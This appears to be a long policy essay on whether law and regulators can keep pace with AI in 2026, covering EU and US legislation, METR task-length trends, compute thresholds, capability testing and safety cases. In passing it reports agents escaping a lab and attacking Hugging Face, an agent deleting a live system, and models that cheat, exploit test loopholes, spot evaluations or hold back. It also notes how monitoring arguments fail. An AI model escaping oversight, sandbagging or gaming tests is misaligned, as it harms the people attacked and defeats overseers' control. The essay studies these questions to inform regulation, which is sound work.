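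Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it widely. Engineers make a discovery, then turn it into products, and businesses and governments slowly reorganise around those products. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to notice failures and correct them.

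Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because this would leave society more vulnerable if one of them failed. They prefer measures that would help however AI turns out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is mainly about how fast society changes, so the progress of 2026, including METR's figures, doesn't refute it. A disappointing model doesn't confirm it either, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers not to adopt their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. In November 2026 the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it was boring.

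In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

In September, Narayanan explained why in a note about a chart Anthropic had published on how much of its work AI was doing. Many software companies, he wrote, now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which slows progress but keeps them in control. A closed loop, in which AI develops its own successors without people, could end that control. He thinks such loops are arguably a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or definitions of superintelligence.

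This position is notable for a leading sceptic, because a limit on closed loops would restrict what labs do in private, before anyone had been harmed. It is also close to Amodei's proposal for speed limits on AI that takes over its own development. Narayanan still doubts that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because he thinks the main obstacles lie outside the lab.

The 2026 incidents do expose a weak point in the normal-technology argument. Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require somebody to adopt the technology. Agents that escape from a lab can attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital has never bought an AI product.

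### Software flaws as a test of resilience

Cybersecurity is the best current test of resilience, because AI has suddenly made software flaws much easier to find. The technology site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the total for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

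This lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The number of known weaknesses more than doubled and the internet kept working, presumably because attackers also need time, money and a reason to choose a target. Defenders can use the same tools. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

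But attackers still exploited more flaws, because the share held steady while the total grew sharply. They exploited roughly 1,400 (1.4%) of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Repairs are also falling behind outside the richest companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix.

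Hurried repairs can do damage too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes a rise in cyber incidents in November, some of which the organisations affected blamed on rushed patches that crashed their systems. (His tone suggests that he doesn't entirely believe them.)

Attacks may not stay so rare. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The newer model's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a real company would be harder to attack. But if the share stays near 1.4% because skilled attackers are scarce, cheap AI could raise it.

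Even if the share stays low, the result may not apply to extinction. When criminals lock a hospital's files, staff restore a backup, the software's maker issues a fix and other hospitals install it. No such recovery is possible after extinction. Even an engineered pandemic that fell far short of extinction would be harder to recover from than a cyberattack, because vaccines usually take months or years to develop and distribute.

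Resilience is more useful against the steps that might lead to an existential catastrophe than against the catastrophe itself. Companies that sell genetic material can screen their orders, cities can stockpile masks, and power companies can keep their grids running without AI. Each of these measures makes a small failure less likely to grow and gives people more time to switch off a dangerous system. These measures would do little against a system that already controlled the factories, communications and weapons people would need to fight back.

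## Whether law can keep pace with AI

Emergency plans and screening give governments time to act. Many people doubt that governments can act fast enough, because a major law takes years and AI improves every month. The European Union has the longest record to check that doubt against, since it has taken a general AI law from proposal to enforcement.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The table combines the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) with later dates from the law firm CMS and from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

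| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | The two sides reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
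| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission starts enforcing those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside other regulated products apply, 12 months late |

The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force, and the Commission had to wait another 24 months before it could enforce the duties on frontier developers.

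The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for models that could do almost anything. National governments added a title on general-purpose AI in their position of December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. They had been discussing the addition for about a year, so its adoption six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT was a coincidence. Lawmakers added the stricter duties for models with systemic risk only in the final negotiations of 2023. If the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it would have lacked the duties that matter most for existential risk, and lawmakers would have had to reopen it.

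The AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Omnibus's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the deadline. CMS blames the delay on late standards and guidance and on national authorities that were slow to set themselves up. The Commission also wanted to make European business more competitive, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason. The duties on frontier developers kept their original date.

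### A Senate bill expected within a week

US senators did not introduce the AI safety bill that seemed most likely to pass. On 10 September 2026, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, Gold described a dispute over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell had already publicly raised concerns.

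President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, for a bill requiring AI companies to control a "kill switch" for their own systems. He thought nothing more ambitious could pass soon. Semafor's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) quotes him as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the lame-duck weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

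By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that, unless the parties agreed, any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

Members have since turned to the Congress that convenes in January 2027, in which Democrats will hold both chambers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two House Democrats and a Republican are forming a caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. A caucus and a committee could help members learn about AI and find votes, but neither would require anything of developers. The new majority would still need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

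### How much AI changes during a delay

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI can complete, METR's measure of progress, doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, a simple formula gives the growth during any delay:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The EU postponed its stand-alone high-risk duties by 16 months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 4.4 times, growing about 22-fold. Over the 24 months of a Congress, it would double 6.7 times, growing about 100-fold. The longest task length METR has found for a public model is 27 hours. Growing 22-fold from there would bring it to about 15 working weeks, and growing 100-fold would bring it to well over a year of a person's work.

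These results depend heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put it at about seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. The table uses both figures.

| Delay | Example | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 16 months | Postponement of the stand-alone high-risk duties | 22-fold | 5-fold |
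| 24 months | One full Congress | 100-fold | 11-fold |

The slower rate fits the years when the EU negotiated its AI Act. It implies nearly 50-fold growth over those 39 months, which helps explain why the 2021 draft needed so much rewriting.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% change would move the 100-fold figure to as low as 67-fold or as high as 170-fold. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two skilled people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

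A task that takes 22 times as long is also not 22 times as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the figures for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

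The strongest doubts about METR's trend concern work outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Real work is messier than a test with checkable answers. Naam also found that the length of tasks AI handled at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, lawmakers have more time than the table suggests.

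None of these figures measures danger. An agent that needs ten minutes to break into a hospital's network is more dangerous than one that spends a month on a tax return. The risk also depends on the developer's safeguards and the access it gives the agent. Many laws, such as those against murder, apply whatever method is used and don't need updating when AI improves. Rapid progress mainly threatens rules that depend on technical facts, such as a compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities.

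### Six days in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles shows how fast a regulator can act when it already has the power. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the department barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

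Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department modified Waymo's operating permit. This did not require a new law or a court's permission. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so any delay hurts the company. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the order did not apply.

Six days slightly understates the response time, because the department knew of similar incidents on 18 May. The department's power to act also took years to create. California's legislature authorised it to regulate self-driving cars in 2012, and the rules for carrying passengers without a driver took effect in 2018, while the cars were still rare. Regulators could respond within a week because legislators had debated the subject long before.

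No American agency has a comparable permit that it could modify if a frontier developer's agents misbehaved, although the MONITOR Act would create one. Even then, six days might be too slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so an order that took six days would have arrived after the attack ended. It could have stopped OpenAI from repeating the experiment, but that is useful only if the first accident is survivable. Other drivers could also film Waymo's mistakes because they happened on a public road, whereas a lab's staff may be the only people who can see what an experimental model does.

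### A ban within a year

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, also banned "nudifier" systems. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify existing rules. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, which drew global outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). In March, members of the European Parliament called for the Omnibus to include the ban, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Governments and Parliament agreed on the package on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

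The EU went from a scandal to a working prohibition in less than a year, partly because a suitable bill was already moving and businesses wanted the rest of it passed before August. The ban was also easy to write, because most people can recognise a fake nude image and hardly anyone would defend the product in public.

A limit on superintelligence has none of these advantages. People disagree about what superintelligence is, powerful companies want to build it, and many voters would like the medical benefits. Even the nudification ban took about eight months from Parliament's position to the date it applied. On METR's current trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow nearly fivefold in that time.

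### Rules that can change without a new law

One way to keep a statute useful as technology changes is to impose a broad duty, such as the duty of care in the Senate draft, and let someone else supply the details. Such a duty doesn't go out of date, because what counts as reasonable care changes as engineers learn more. If a lab discovered a cheap way to detect deception, its rivals would find it harder to claim that they had taken reasonable care without using it.

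But companies need to know what to do before a court tells them, so someone has to write the details promptly. EU legislators finished their part of the duties for high-risk AI in 2024 and left the technical specifications to standards bodies. Delegating the work only shifted the delay, because the standards bodies were late and the legislators then postponed the duties.

An agency can also update a threshold faster than a legislature can. Under the AI Act, the Commission may change the threshold for models with systemic risk, which is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Six months is quick for European legislation, but on METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete roughly triples in that time. Under California's SB 53, officials review the law's definitions every year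 but can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to pass as another bill. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if dangerous models became cheaper to train. An agency could be allowed to move the threshold either way, but companies would lobby it for a higher one, and a president who wanted faster development could order one.

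Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. They suit AI, where today's rules may prove useless, and they can persuade sceptics to vote for a measure they would reject as permanent. But a law can lapse because legislators cannot agree on its replacement. The main US programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists lapsed this way in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked the quick vote it needed, and inspectors lost their authority when the deadline passed. An AI safety law with an expiry date would run the same risk, so it would be safer to keep the old rules in force until legislators replaced them.

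Emergency powers let officials act without waiting for a vote. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for referring a dangerous model is fast enough when a company is only about to release it, but too slow for agents that have already escaped. Officials also can't issue an order about an incident that the developer hasn't detected, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. Emergency powers are also easy to abuse, so the bill limits how long an order lasts.

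Licensed private evaluators could keep the tests current. A specialist firm can hire engineers at market salaries and replace a test as soon as models outgrow it, while an agency may need months to consult the public on a change. But evaluators depend on the companies they examine. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had unusual access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason in a race, but readers still had to take the conclusions largely on trust.

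A statute could remove some of this difficulty by giving the regulator a right to see the unredacted evidence. Officials would then need enough expertise to judge it, and METR says that even its own researchers and Anthropic's saw several plausible interpretations of much of it. Private evaluation can help a government act faster, but the government still has to employ people who understand AI.

### Law or politics?

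Most of the delay comes from political disagreement. The EU's institutions took 39 months to pass the AI Act and about eight to pass the Omnibus. The comparison is a little unfair because amending a law is easier than writing one, but the nudification ban was a new prohibition and passed just as quickly. In the Senate, negotiators had a draft and expected to introduce it within a week, but they stopped because they disagreed about its contents.

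Congress has moved quickly on a dangerous technology before. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act put nuclear materials and reactors under a government monopoly, a far more drastic step than licensing. Members of Congress all accepted that the bomb worked, and argued hard about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge.

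Legal procedure also causes delay, though. The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto deliberately let disagreement slow legislation, so that a narrow majority can't impose drastic changes. A country could abolish such rules and pass an AI law sooner, but the next majority could repeal it just as fast. Some delay would remain even if everyone agreed. The EU had already enacted its high-risk duties, but still postponed them because writing standards and staffing new authorities takes time. For frontier AI that work may take longer, since the engineers who would write the standards don't yet know how to make a very capable model safe.

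The parts of regulation that take longest to set up are therefore worth starting early. Congress could fund a team of inspectors and give an agency access to developers' records without first settling when the agency should halt a model. Members who disagree about the size of the danger might still agree to that, and a later Congress that wanted stricter limits would have people ready to enforce them.

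Waiting for agreement is riskier. The nudification ban and the Atomic Energy Act both followed harm that everyone could see. To prevent an extinction, legislators would have to act on the evidence of smaller accidents. Such evidence has already had some effect, since members of Congress wrote their strongest AI safety bills yet in the five months after the attack on Hugging Face, but they had passed none of them by early December.

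## Whether regulators can tell a dangerous system from a safe one

If Congress passed one of those bills, officials would still need a way to tell which models are dangerous. A statute can require a developer to build a safe model, but it can't supply the methods engineers would need to build one or inspectors would need to check it.

After a series of steamboat boiler explosions, Congress passed a law in 1838 that made owners have their boilers inspected, but the law set no test and many inspectors didn't know what to look for. The explosions continued. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to fill each boiler with water at well above its working pressure to see whether it held. By then, engineers in Philadelphia had spent years experimenting on boilers, partly with federal money. AI regulators today are closer to the situation of 1838, when inspectors had no prescribed test for telling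 a dangerous boiler from a safe one.

### Counting calculations

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behavior scores well on practice tasks) and other material changes the developer makes.

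In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company and California are counting much the same thing. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside California's legal definition of a frontier model.

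Anthropic hasn't said which of its models fell below SB 53's threshold for frontier models. A commenter on that post guesses that several versions of Claude Opus were below it and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models were above it. If so, the law still covers Anthropic as a company, but the requirements to plan for and report on frontier models don't apply to those versions of Opus. Anthropic tests them anyway, but a less careful company might not test similar models.

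The gap could grow. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10^26 operations. Such a developer would have no obligations under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, which support the lower threshold the company has wanted since June. But Anthropic has little reason to invent a loophole it is asking lawmakers to close.

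The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the AI Act's recitals also count the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic data, such as practice problems that one model writes for another to learn from. The EU's rule should therefore cover more of the Claude models, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether any of the capable ones also fell below 10^25.

Either threshold will become outdated as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 calculations in about 15 months. But a low threshold also covers models that raise little concern. GPT-4, which crossed 10^25 in 2023, is far weaker than current models. The technology investor David Sacks objected in October that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses a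 10^25 threshold, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

The AI Act partly deals with both errors by making its threshold a presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Officials have to measure capabilities to decide either case.

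### Spending and pretraining loss

Lawmakers could regulate by the size of the developer instead. Accountants can check revenue and research spending, and a company can't reduce them just by using a more efficient training method. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total spending may therefore track its abilities better than the size of its largest training run does. But regulators can't tell from spending which of a company's models is dangerous, and the rules wouldn't cover a small company with an efficient method.

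OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in November. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. 凤凰网 gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

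| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

He also worries that a limit on loss would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. His evidence is thin. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the bigger ones misbehaved less, but the biggest, Fable 5.2, was the most aware that it was being tested.

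The table compares these triggers with a direct test of capability.

| Trigger | When officials can know it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Capable models that need less computing power |
| Developer's revenue or spending | From company accounts | A small company with an efficient method |
| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | Abilities that reinforcement learning adds |
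| Measured capability | Mostly after training | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

### What capability tests miss

A capability test checks whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network. Success is strong evidence that the model has that ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have held back.

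Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also caught many cases of cheating. This method works only while a model's reasoning is readable and honest, and OpenAI has since reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat harder to read.

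Testing also takes more human labor as models improve. METR needs people to do a task to measure how long it takes them, and the best public models can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Having three people attempt each of 100 such tasks would take 8,100 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. ErnestScribbler points out that no human succeeded at some of METR's tasks, so METR had to estimate how long those would take. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the estimates of what AI can do by 28% to 47%.

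Some important abilities can't be graded against an answer key. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that takes research judgement, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results slightly ease the worry that AI will take over AI research, but a regulator who used them would be relying on the opinions of a few graders.

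A laboratory test can't reproduce every setting in which people will use a model. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed badly set access controls. If Amazon is right, a test of the agent alone might have found nothing wrong, because the danger depended on what staff allowed it to access.

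### Judging a threshold

Developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research, which it meets if AI doubles the pace at which its models' capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's November documents. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a share filing the next day, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible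 because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall progress, but a regulator who read only the safety report could have missed the more important statement.

METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has told investors that it has previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

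Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for models that can help with novel weapons. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

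His doubt is hard to answer. Nobody can responsibly ask testers to create a new pathogen, so a company has to infer a model's ability from safer substitutes, such as written questions and planning exercises. A model that lacked one crucial skill might improve steadily on these substitutes for years without becoming dangerous, then become dangerous as soon as it gained that skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

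Researchers can test some of these abilities more directly. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from genetic material.

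About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. That gap was just short of statistical significance.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. So few people in either group finished that a trial this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

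The result was also out of date by the time the researchers published it in February 2026, because developers had already released stronger models. By December, the models in the trial were well over a year old. A regulator could pay for a new trial every few months, but each would still take a summer's work and describe models that companies had already replaced. A trial with novices also can't settle whether Mythos 5.2 would help experts design a novel weapon, which is closer to what the higher threshold covers.

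### Safety cases

Regulators in some industries require a safety case rather than trying to specify every test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to find the hazards and explain how it controls them, which suits a technology that its maker understands better than the government does.

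*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe. Suppose a lab wants to run thousands of coding agents on its own computers. It could argue that the agents are too weak to break out, and support this with tests in which they tried and failed. It could argue that its monitoring would stop them if they tried, and test this by having experts play the part of a hostile agent. Or it could argue that the agents wouldn't try to break out.

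The first argument gets weaker with every new model. The third requires a way to read a model's goals, and nobody has one. For the most capable systems, that leaves the argument from monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face shows how that argument can fail, since OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim.

Someone then has to judge the argument. The developer's staff know the most but work for the company that wants to launch. Outside evaluators often depend on what the developer tells them. METR's review of GPT-5 used an "assurance checklist" of questions to OpenAI, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The method is sensible if the developer answers honestly. Government experts could demand the underlying records, but few governments employ people who could find flaws in a frontier lab's argument.

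Even an experienced assessor can accept a bad safety case. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A contractor had prepared its safety case, another company had advised on it and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work was careless, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than thirty years must be safe. An AI company whose models have never caused a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

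### What aviation regulators can count

Aviation regulators can use crash records as well as arguments to judge whether an aircraft is safe. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked. Manufacturers then learned to design against metal fatigue.

The limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours also came from accident records. European guidance explains the reasoning. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

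1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The 100 was a guess, but the other two numbers came from real accidents. For an AI takeover, all three would be guesses.

Engineers can sometimes estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In 1975, an American government study estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Those parts had service records, and engineers knew how they worked together. An AI model has no separate part that stops it from deceiving people, so there is no failure rate to look up.

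A developer could instead count safe runs. If an agent completes a million independent tasks without trying to escape, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it tries in fewer than three of every million tasks on average. A lab that ran ten million tasks a day could still see up to 30 attempts a day. The rule also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, which would be false if the agent were behaving safely only until it found a better opportunity to escape.

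### What to require now

California is trying to reduce this ignorance by collecting evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. That is reasonable when the companies have most of the expertise, but the law has to require the right evidence. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack. The law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A regulator should hear about every escape from a test environment, even if no one is hurt.

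Lawmakers could make a company subject to inspection once it crosses a threshold for either spending or compute. Inspectors could then examine all of its advanced models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and those it uses only internally. The strictness of the required safeguards should depend on test results, since neither spending nor compute is a good guide to how strict they need to be.

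Regulators can collect some useful facts without judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify that division. An auditor could find, for example, that a lab spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable and 4% on other research, including safety. Regulators can use such figures to spot a company that is speeding up, though a company that moves slowly can also build something dangerous.

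A regulator could also require precautions that an engineer can inspect directly. It is much easier to check whether a test environment has a working internet connection than whether an agent would use one to attack somebody. Amodei has suggested that a company wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it while it can do less damage.

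When tests are inconclusive, the rule should be to apply the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Some harmless models will get security they don't need, but that does far less harm than weak security for a dangerous one. Safeguards may not be enough for a system far more capable than any before it, and its developer may have no evidence that could satisfy a careful regulator. Legislators need to decide in advance what happens in that case, because most of the bills before Congress would let a company release a model that nobody knows how to judge.

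## Whether developers keep promises that cost them

When nobody can tell whether a model is safe and no law settles the matter, the developer's own promises may be the only thing that delays a release. Most leading developers have made such promises. Their value depends on whether developers keep them when that costs money or lets a rival get ahead, which can now be judged from several years of conduct.

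### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

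The results varied even more by promise than by company.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what their models shouldn't be used for | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Give safety teams resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
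| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

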